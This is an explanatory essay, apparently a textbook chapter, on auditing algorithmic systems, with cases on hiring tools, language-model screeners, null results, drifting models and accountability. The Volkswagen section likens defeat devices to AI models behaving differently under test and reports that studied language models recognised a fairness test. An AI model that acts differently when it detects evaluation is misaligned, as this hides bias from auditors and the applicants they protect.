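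The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported findings. That left 10.6% of the 772 positions, or about 82, and for Asian applicants, 5.3% of 883 positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, who might investigate one employer rather than all 156.

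The size of the problem also depends on whether one counts positions, applications or people. The 10.6% of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, wrongly reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, when that figure is the share of applications. A smaller share of positions had adverse impact against Asian applicants, but Asian applicants sent about 115,000 applications to those positions, while Black applicants sent about 40,000 to the positions with adverse impact against them.

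Stanford HAI explains the pooled result with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out when the jobs are pooled. The records suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only 17 of the 877 positions tested for white applicants showed adverse impact against them, even before the correction, so few positions strongly favoured other groups over white applicants. Pooling mixed the worst positions with the majority, where the gaps between groups were too small or uncertain to count as adverse impact.

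Even pooling positions by type of occupation hid adverse impact in most cases. Across management jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 9 of the 34 positions had adverse impact before the correction.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their totals too low, because it leaves out affected applicants and excludes positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. The totals probably are too low, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if the people who reported their race performed differently from those who did not. The researchers also could not tell whom the employers eventually hired or whether the games predicted good work. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, while 54% gave none, so an unknown share of the positions may fall outside the US law from which the test comes.

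### Why earlier checks of pymetrics raised no alarm

Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. It reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants across 52 jobs. But the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have fallen below 0.8. The average, though accurate, could not show whether any particular employer had a problem.

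The company had also passed the audit that it paid for and then promoted. For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked in 2020 whether the software correctly applied the four-fifths rule to each new model before release, and they could not get a biased model past that test. They also checked that the method for filling in missing game results did not undermine the test.

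The test used a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group and each sex. A model that passes on this group can still fail on the people who apply for a job. Wilson and colleagues recognised that the group might not represent applicants, but were partly reassured by the company's promise to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed. They did not audit that retesting, and they had agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of measure. Their finding that the software did what pymetrics said it did could therefore be correct even if there was adverse impact in some of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

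The records also made it possible to count people who were rejected for every position they applied to, which an audit of a single position can't do. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. pymetrics stored people's game results for 330 days and reused them, so a person whose style of play did not suit one model could easily fail several. Each employer would have seen only its own rejection, even if the applicant had been rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of these people would have done the jobs well.

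### Barcelona's public employment agency

Hiring usually has several stages, and results at one stage may not match those at another. Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

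Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. It corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the shortlisting rates differed by salary and type of contract:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
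| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap between men and women also varied by age. It was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The audit describes the gap as widening with age, but the women's impact ratios from youngest to oldest were 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, which is not a steady decline. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may not reach or consider them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

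Galdón-Clavell is only partly right to present these results as disparities hidden by overall equality, because the equality is in hiring and the disparities are in shortlisting. Overall shortlisting rates also differed between men and women, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. An auditor who had looked only at those overall rates would have found a problem in the early years without dividing the records by salary or age.

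The reasons for the disparities are also uncertain. The records don't include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% lack a gender. The salary bands must leave out many vacancies, because men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three bands. The audit also could not separate the effect of TalentClue's ranking from the choices of the agency's staff, who kept no record of their search terms.

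Some groups were too small for reliable conclusions. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at a rate of 3.51%, less than a third of the men's rate, but this was only about 10 of 285 records, possibly from fewer people. Galdón-Clavell rightly treats the finding as indicative. The figures for candidates from outside the European Union contain an apparent error. The audit gives the group's size as 242 but reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. For one person to make up 0.077% of a group, the group would need about 1,300 people.

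The audit makes dozens of comparisons and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. This matters less for the gaps in mid-salary and full-time vacancies, whose *p*-values were below 0.001, than for gaps that were only marginally significant. But the same person can appear in many records, so tests that treat each record as independent will overstate the certainty of all these results.

### Language models as résumé screeners

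Audits of language models that assess job applications have found bias in opposite directions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with different groups on more than 500 résumés and ranked the résumés by similarity to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%.

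Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found a different pattern in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024): conversational models tended to rate women and applicants from racial minorities slightly higher than otherwise identical men and white applicants. The models assessed real applications for teaching jobs in which the researchers had changed the applicants' apparent race and sex.

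Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the amount of bias they measured depended greatly on the prompt. The models showed little bias when a simple prompt told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

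These results are compatible because the audits tested different systems on different tasks. An embedding model measures the similarity of two texts, while a conversational model follows instructions and has usually had training meant to discourage discrimination. That training may have overcorrected in some models, which would fit the direction of the later results, but none of the three audits isolated its effect. The choice of names may also contribute to the difference. Wilson and Caliskan found that a name's frequency in ordinary text affected the results, so some of the apparent effect of race may come from how common the name is.

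The headline figures also measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of statistical tests in which the models favoured white-associated names, and a test with enough résumés can detect a very small preference. The 12-point figure in Karvonen and Marks's study is a difference in how often candidates would get an interview. Comparing the two numbers therefore does not show which bias is larger.

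An employer could use an embedding model to find promising résumés and then a conversational model to assess them. If the first favoured white applicants and the second favoured Black applicants, the final shortlist could look balanced even though each stage had rejected people because of their names. The employer can't predict the outcome from audits of the separate models, because it depends on the cut-offs and on who applies. The models in these audits also date from 2025 or earlier, so the employer would need to test the current versions with its own prompts.

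### Choosing a measure that can be defended

Auditors can often find one measure that a system passes and another that it fails, so they need a reason for their choice that does not depend on the result. The law sometimes provides one. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for results by job, because the guidelines exist to identify discrimination by a particular employer. A ratio pooled across a vendor's 156 clients is therefore a poor test of compliance. But the law often leaves the choice open. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell used the four-fifths threshold as a benchmark but acknowledged that neither EU nor Spanish law sets an equivalent number.

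Another reason is the harm that a mistake causes. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone flagged as high risk receives a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If a medium or high COMPAS score had added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent about 6.4 more days there on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

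If the same scores had instead been used to offer people places in a helpful treatment programme, the worse mistake would have been leaving out someone who needed it. White reoffenders would then have had the stronger complaint, because COMPAS gave 48% of them a low score, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

ProPublica made a related argument in its reply to Northpointe, contrasting the interests of judges, who are the software's main customers, with those of defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge needs to know how much weight to give a high score, and the predictive value is the right measure for that. For a defendant who would not reoffend, the false positive rate is more relevant because it gives the risk of being wrongly labelled, which the predictive value does not. Since Broward County used the scores to decide whom to hold in jail, an auditor concerned with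 wrongful detention had good reason to put the false positive rate first.

Auditors should also measure results at the point where someone makes a decision. ProPublica counted medium scores as well as high ones because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attracted more interest from supervision agencies than low scores did. For pymetrics, the relevant cut-off depended on the client, since some employers divided recommended applicants into two tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier would need impact ratios for that tier, because the ratios for all recommended applicants could mislead it. In Barcelona, an audit of the agency should examine shortlisting, because employers make the final choice.

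If these reasons support more than one measure, an auditor can name a main measure and unit before seeing the results and report the others alongside it. The auditor can also publish the number of people in each group, position and stage who received each outcome, combining the smallest groups where needed to protect privacy. Chouldechova could test both sides' claims about COMPAS because ProPublica had released its data. Nobody outside pymetrics could have found the affected positions using only the overall selection rates that the company had reported earlier.

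## What it means when an audit finds nothing

The audit that pymetrics paid for in 2020 raised no alarm, even though the models for some of its clients' positions had adverse impact. A null result, meaning one that shows no problem of the kind tested for, has four possible explanations:

- The system does not have the problem.
- The system has the problem, but the test was too weak to detect it.
- The problem lies outside what the auditor tested.
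- The system behaved differently during the test, or has changed since.

An auditor who wants readers to accept the first explanation has to give them reasons to reject the other three.

### Too few applicants

The earlier gap between 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women was not statistically significant, with a *z* of about 1.4. If a hiring tool selects the same proportions of 400 men and 400 women, *z* is about 2.8 and the gap is significant. The tool is no more biased in the second case, but the auditor has more evidence.

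More data raises a test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a problem that exists. If the tool truly selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, an auditor with 100 applicants per group has only about a 29% chance of getting a significant result. With 400 per group, the chance is about 81%. Researchers often aim for 80%, and as *Replication of null results* points out, a study with that much power still misses a real effect one time in five. Smaller gaps need far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 45%, the auditor would need about 1,565 applicants per group.

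When an audit has low statistical power, finding nothing gives little reassurance. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 tools that have the 10-point gap and 1,000 fair ones, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 applicants per group, the auditor would find nothing in about 710 of the biased tools and 950 of the fair ones. A null result would therefore lower the chance that a tool is biased only from 50% to about 43%. With 400 applicants per group, it would lower the chance to about 17%.

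Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of bias. If a tool normally selects half of all applicants, it would reject everyone in a group of four by chance about 6% of the time, so even rejecting all four would not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate this limit for groups of different sizes. An auditor who reports "no significant disparity" for such a small group has not really tested it. The auditing procedure in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", which would be more accurate here.

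To support a claim that a tool is fair, an auditor can use an equivalence test, one of the methods that *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends to biologists. The auditor first decides how large a gap would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. The burden of proof falls on whoever says the tool is fair, as it does under a presumption of non-compliance. With 100 applicants per group and selection rates near 45%, the tool would fail this test even if the two observed rates were identical. With 1,000 per group, it would pass if the observed gap was at most about 1.3 points.

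Auditors can also measure an audit's statistical power by planting an effect of known size in the data and checking how often they detect it. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits of AI models' benchmark scores. With 200 test questions, one method detected a planted ten-point advantage in at least 96% of simulated audits. A more cautious rule, which almost never raised a false alarm, detected the same advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. An auditor who used the cautious rule would usually find nothing even when a ten-point advantage existed.

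### No failures in 300 tests

Some auditors look for individual failures, such as a chatbot giving the wrong voting deadline, instead of gaps between groups. If none of *n* tests fails, and *n* is more than 30, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

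The rule follows from the probability that a system passes every test, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if it fails at a rate of *p* and the *n* tests are independent. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, or about 3/*n* when *p* is small. For 300 tests the limit is 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the system makes a million decisions, 300 clean tests are therefore compatible with 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to ten failures in a million would take 300,000 clean tests.

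Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, explain why auditors can rarely do better than such a limit. One counterexample is enough to prove that a system breaks a rule. If a travel site promises to list the cheapest flights first, an auditor only has to find one flight listed above a cheaper one. To prove that the site always keeps its promise, the auditor would have to try every possible search. Software that classifies images has far more possible inputs than any auditor could test. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a clean result after *n* tests as an estimated failure rate below 1/*n*. That figure is not a safe upper limit, because a system that fails once in every *n* cases would still pass *n* tests about 37% of the time.

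Even the limit of 3/*n* depends on two assumptions that audits often break. The first is that the tests are independent. If an auditor asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot tends to get all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong, the evidence is closer to that from 30 tests than from 300, and the limit rises to about 10%.

The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a tenth of voters' questions are in Spanish, and a chatbot answers one in five of those wrongly but makes no mistakes in English. Its overall error rate is 2%. An auditor who asks 300 questions in English will find no errors and calculate an upper limit of 1%. That limit is correct for English questions but too low for voters as a whole, and asking more questions in English would lower it further.

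### Problems outside the test

An auditor may also miss a problem because of the measure, the data or the way the question is asked. At pymetrics, pooling selection rates across positions hid the affected positions. On X, switching the algorithm on affected opinions but switching it off had no comparable effect, so an audit that tested only switching it off could have missed the effect.

Faulty records can hide a disparity as well. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring. Their models looked unbiased by the usual measures, but the researchers found a disparity of 10 percentage points once they corrected for bias in the test data. The paper also warns that a tool may appear unbiased because it assesses everyone badly. A tool that chose applicants at random would select nearly equal shares of every group, so it would pass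 a fairness audit despite being useless to the employer.

An audit can find nothing because its questions give the system no opportunity to show a preference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five language models to rank applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care, and allowed ties. When the four applications in a set were identical except for names associated with different races, the models always declared a tie. The models also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so Vohra and Ravikiran concluded that the ties did not show whether race affected the models' judgements. They instead based their findings on rankings of applications that also differed in quality, arranged so that no racial group had stronger applications overall.

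### Volkswagen's emissions tests

An auditor can choose the right measure, collect plenty of data and still get a misleading result if the product behaves differently under test. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notified Volkswagen that it had violated the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had installed software in some diesel cars to detect emissions tests and turn on the full emissions controls only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

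More tests of the same kind would not have helped, since each would have added another clean result. Regulators needed tests that the software would not detect. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency wrote to manufacturers that month announcing extra evaluations to look for such software. Algorithms and AI models can also behave differently under test. The language models that Vohra and Ravikiran studied nearly always identified an undisguised fairness test when asked what it was for.

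### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

A company may also change its system partway through a study for unrelated reasons. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook's algorithmic and chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It found no detectable effect on political attitudes, even though the sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in hostility between the parties. It also found that the algorithm reduced the share of untrustworthy content in people's feeds by 40.9% compared with the chronological feed.

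Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithmic feed had changed during the experiment. Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the study had not reported them. In a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. A considerable part of the difference between the two feeds may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

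Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that their results might have differed if they had compared the chronological feed with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues considered this insufficient, because the ranking system had changed during the experiment. The journal *Science*, which had published the study, added an editorial in September 2024 to warn readers more prominently, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

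The criticism applies more strongly to the finding about what people saw than to the null result on their attitudes. Even the 24% figure is not directly comparable with the 40.9%, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods only partly overlap. Nobody has shown that the ordinary algorithm would have changed people's attitudes, but for part of the experiment the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The null result therefore can't rule out an effect on attitudes from the feed that Facebook ran before the election, or from the one it has run since. The title of a 2025 paper, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, reports one later change.

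The researchers had preregistered their plan, but Meta did not have to register changes to the feed. The public still does not know exactly when it made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by improving its algorithm while researchers are studying it, though they do not claim that Meta did so.

### The same audit a year later

Even if a system doesn't change during an audit, its owner may change it afterwards. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how much this matters by running the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The three audits sent a total of 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

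In each request, a model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The founders differed only in their names, which signalled sex and one of six origins, and in their universities. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Each run used each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times, or 5,400 requests in total.

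Facchini audited four models in 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting service that Facchini used no longer offered the DeepSeek model in the same way. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which includes a date to identify a fixed version. Facchini gave it the same prompts, but its pattern of preferences had changed. Across all nine comparisons combined, a change that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

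In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with white American names. In 2026 this difference was gone, and the advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk from about €17,000 to €13,000. An auditor who first tested the model in September 2026 would have found no preference for French names, but would have been wrong to assume that there had been none a year earlier.

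The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any one of these differences. The audit used only six French names, and no single change remained significant after Facchini allowed for variation between names and corrected for multiple comparisons. A repeat in October 2026 detected no change since September, which suggests that the differences over the year were more than ordinary variation, though one repeat is limited evidence of how much results ordinarily vary. Facchini's records from 2025 also show only which model the program requested, not which one answered.

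Other models seem to have changed faster. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured founders from elite universities by 0.71 standard deviations in September 2026 and by 0.88 five weeks later. The increase was statistically significant, though it could be a temporary fluctuation.

New versions also showed old preferences in different ways. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and with its successor the gap grew to 33 points. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

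The choice of start-up could also produce a null result. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models with six different pitches. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favoured founders from elite universities on average, but not when the start-up worked on climate technology, so an auditor who tested only that pitch would have found no such preference.

Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to a whole class of models and persists, while the evidence about any one model expires. The first claim is well supported for this task, since founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair. The second claim is too sweeping, because the 2025 audit was still right a year later about the direction of the preference, and Facchini's tests ruled out a change of 0.2 standard deviations or more in GPT-4.1's preference. The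 exact size of the gaps and some of the smaller preferences did go out of date. Null results are especially likely to do so, because even a modest shift can create a gap where there was none.

### When to repeat an audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini's review of providers' documents suggests that this is too long for models that employers rent. The notice that providers promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for the models in the study but gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but an employer could not have noticed the switch from the model's answers alone.

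Aviation is stricter. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft systems. After a change, approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. This rule would work for a vendor that trains its own hiring model, because the vendor knows what it has changed. An employer that rents a model usually doesn't know what has changed, so the provider would have to supply the evidence.

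Repeating a full audit after every update would be expensive, and a practitioner consulted for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warned against reassessing systems after every minor change. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there is no consensus on which changes should require a new certificate. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register of what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, prompts, data and settings, with a date for reviewing it. Depending on the change, the organisation might only record it, ask someone to confirm that the evidence still holds, or repeat the test.

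For a hiring tool, it would be reasonable to require a new audit when the vendor replaces the model, or when the employer moves the cut-off or starts using the tool for a different kind of job. To catch unannounced changes, the employer could also run the same few hundred test applications every month. It would need to run them several times at the start to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and could then order a full audit if later results fell outside that range. An annual deadline is still useful because the applicants may change even if the software does not.

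### What to report with a null result

Publishing a null result is more useful than publishing nothing, since an employer that publishes no audit may have found nothing, found a problem or never looked. But readers need to know which problems the audit has made unlikely. Vohra and Ravikiran set a good example. They sent 40,726 requests to their five models and found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. Because an earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked Asian applicants 0.067 places lower than white applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether they could rule out an effect that large.

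After collecting more data, they could rule out any penalty for Black applicants greater than 0.052 places in hiring. They could have missed penalties of up to 0.132 places for loans and 0.232 for emergency care, so they claimed to have excluded an effect as large as the earlier one only for hiring. When they planted disparities in the emergency care rankings, they measured one of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They warned that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair.

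A report on an ordinary hiring tool can give the same information in a few sentences. It might say, "In June 2026 we compared selection rates for 400 men and 400 women who applied for warehouse jobs at one employer. The employer used version 4.2 of the tool with a cut-off score of 60. We found no significant difference. The audit had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. We did not examine race, age, other jobs or what happened at interview."

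## How transparency, interpretability and accountability differ

A system can have transparency, interpretability or accountability without the other two, although people who write about algorithms often treat them as nearly the same thing. For example, an employer that publishes an audit report on its hiring tool has told outsiders something about the tool, but it has not explained why the tool prefers some applicants to others, and a rejected applicant may still have nobody to complain to.

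### Three definitions

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system to people outside it. The information may be source code, training data, error rates or just the fact that the system exists. Transparency also depends on who receives the information, since a company can show a regulator documents that it keeps from customers.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system produces its outputs. It depends on the person as well as the system, because a statistician can follow formulas that most job applicants can't. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Lipton's use of "transparency" can also confuse readers, because it refers to a person's grasp of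 how a model works, which is a kind of interpretability under the definition above.

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European Union institutions, calls the two parties an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, a superior or even a journalist.

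Those consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can often only recommend a remedy and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition and count as accountability any relation in which an actor explains itself and a forum judges it. Bovens keeps them because the possibility of consequences, even if they never follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information.

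Software can't be the accountable party, because it has no duties and nothing to lose. Asking whether a hiring algorithm is accountable means asking who must answer for it, and to whom.

### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it:

- many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for a particular harm
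- bugs: developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of software, and so as nobody's fault
- blaming the computer: people speak as if the machine had made the decision
- ownership without liability: companies claim the rights of owners over their software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does

Suppose the screening tool from the earlier examples rejects a qualified woman and she complains. The recruiter says her score was too low. The employer says it bought the tool from a specialist, and the vendor says the employer chose the cut-off. The vendor's developers say the model learned from the employer's past hires. All four statements may be true, but there is still no one who must answer to her.

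Under Bovens's definition, the actor can be an organisation as well as an individual, so a law can name one organisation that has to answer for the result, however many others contributed. New York City's Local Law 144 does something like this by requiring the employer that uses the tool to obtain a bias audit. But the employer can answer for the tool only if the vendor gives it enough information.

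### Three hard cases

Suppose a city's housing office ranks applicants by a published formula that gives ten points for each year of residence and twenty for each child. The system is transparent because the formula is public, and easy to interpret because anyone can calculate a score by hand. But if the office refuses to hear from an applicant who says it recorded two children instead of three, it is not accountable to that applicant. It may still be accountable to the city council, which can question the director and change the formula. Calling a system accountable therefore tells people little unless they know who it is accountable to.

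Suppose a bank uses a secret model to block suspicious payments, and pays $50 to every customer whose payment it blocks by mistake. The bank faces a consequence for each error but never has to justify one, so this is compensation without accountability in Bovens's sense. Many customers might reasonably prefer it to the housing office's arrangement. But the bank has no reason to prevent an error if prevention costs more than $50, even if the error makes a customer miss a rent payment. If a tribunal could examine the model in private, demand reasons and order changes, the bank would be accountable to the tribunal even though the model stayed secret from everyone else.

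A readable model can also be unfair. Suppose a hiring tool's only rule is to reject anyone who has had a career break. If breaks are as common as in the earlier example (40% of women and 10% of men), the tool advances 60% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.67. Anyone can see why the tool rejected a particular applicant, but calculating the ratio also requires data on who applied. Readability does make the unfairness easier to fix, since the employer can see which rule to change.

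### The Apple Card inquiry

A dispute over the Apple Card shows how the three ideas differ. Apple launched the credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. The bank offered a technology entrepreneur a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and a customer service agent could not explain why. He complained on Twitter on 7 November, and one of Apple's co-founders then reported a large gap between his terms and his wife's. Within days the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

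The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator, opened an investigation and described it in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much outcomes differ between groups when other recorded characteristics are the same. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through policies that looked neutral but had unequal effects.

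The bank was also able to explain to the department why it had made each decision that people complained about, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. In many couples, the partners had different records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage, but they had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms.

The department did fault the bank's treatment of its customers. Federal law required lenders to give reasons when they refused credit, but not when they set a low limit, so many cardholders did not know what their limits were based on. They also had to wait six months to appeal. The bank dropped that rule after the complaints, which suggested to the department that the bank could always have reviewed limits sooner. Apple later explained on its website what data the decisions were based on.

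The lending model was therefore interpretable enough for the bank to explain individual decisions, but the bank had not made those explanations available to the people affected. The bank was accountable to a regulator that could demand its records and enforce lending law. It was much less accountable to its customers, and the couples who got a quick review were the ones whose complaints had spread on Twitter.

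The department's finding on discrimination is persuasive for the question it asked. But comparing women with men who have equivalent credit characteristics leaves out any disadvantage that reaches women through those characteristics, and the department itself says that credit histories reflect past discrimination. Its report also doesn't give the size of the remaining differences or the smallest gap the analysis could have detected, so outsiders cannot check how strong the null result is.

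### From disclosure to seeing

Many proposals to regulate algorithms assume that if companies disclosed more they would behave better. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Disclosure lets outsiders see the system.
2. People who can see the system can understand it.
3. People who understand it can recognise what is wrong with it.
4. Once people know about a wrong, someone puts it right.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. If a system learns from data, its source code contains the method of learning but not the rule that the system learned. People also can't be sure that the published code produced the decision in their own case. Randomness makes the problem worse, as in the US diversity visa lottery. An official could rerun an honest lottery program until a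 favoured applicant won, and publishing the program, its inputs and its results would not expose the fraud.

Disclosures also go out of date, since companies regularly change systems such as search rankings and spam filters. Even an accurate disclosure can reveal too little. Cen and Alur describe how X published the structure of its recommendation system, which showed that half the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. This was new and useful information, but not enough to establish whether the feed obeyed any particular rule. Ananny and Crawford (2018) add in *Seeing without Knowing* that an organisation can disclose so much that nobody finds the part that matters.

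Secrecy is also sometimes justified. A tax authority that published the signs of evasion it looks for would help people evade tax. Kroll and colleagues make a similar argument about credit scoring, where borrowers could change whatever the lender measures without becoming any safer to lend to. The argument is less convincing for credit, because lenders evidently still find the scores useful even though borrowers already know ways to raise them. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who improve their scores by requesting higher credit lines while spending the same as before, and notes that the scoring companies FICO and Experian publish advice on raising a score.

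These objections apply mainly to publishing code. A company can also disclose selection rates, error rates and the number of successful appeals without teaching anyone to cheat. If the details must stay secret, a regulator can see them in confidence, as New York's did, or the operator can provide a cryptographic proof that it followed its own rule.

### From seeing to understanding

Disclosure does not help people who can't understand what it reveals. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, gives three reasons an algorithm may be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, the observer may lack the technical skill to read it, or the calculation may involve so many variables that it doesn't resemble human reasoning. Publishing the algorithm removes only the secrecy. Outsiders can hire experts to read it, but even experts can't follow a calculation so unlike human reasoning.

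Lipton separates three ways of understanding how a model works:

- simulatability: a person can go through the whole calculation in a reasonable time
- decomposability: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp
- algorithmic transparency: people understand the training method, and can prove, for instance, that it always arrives at the same solution

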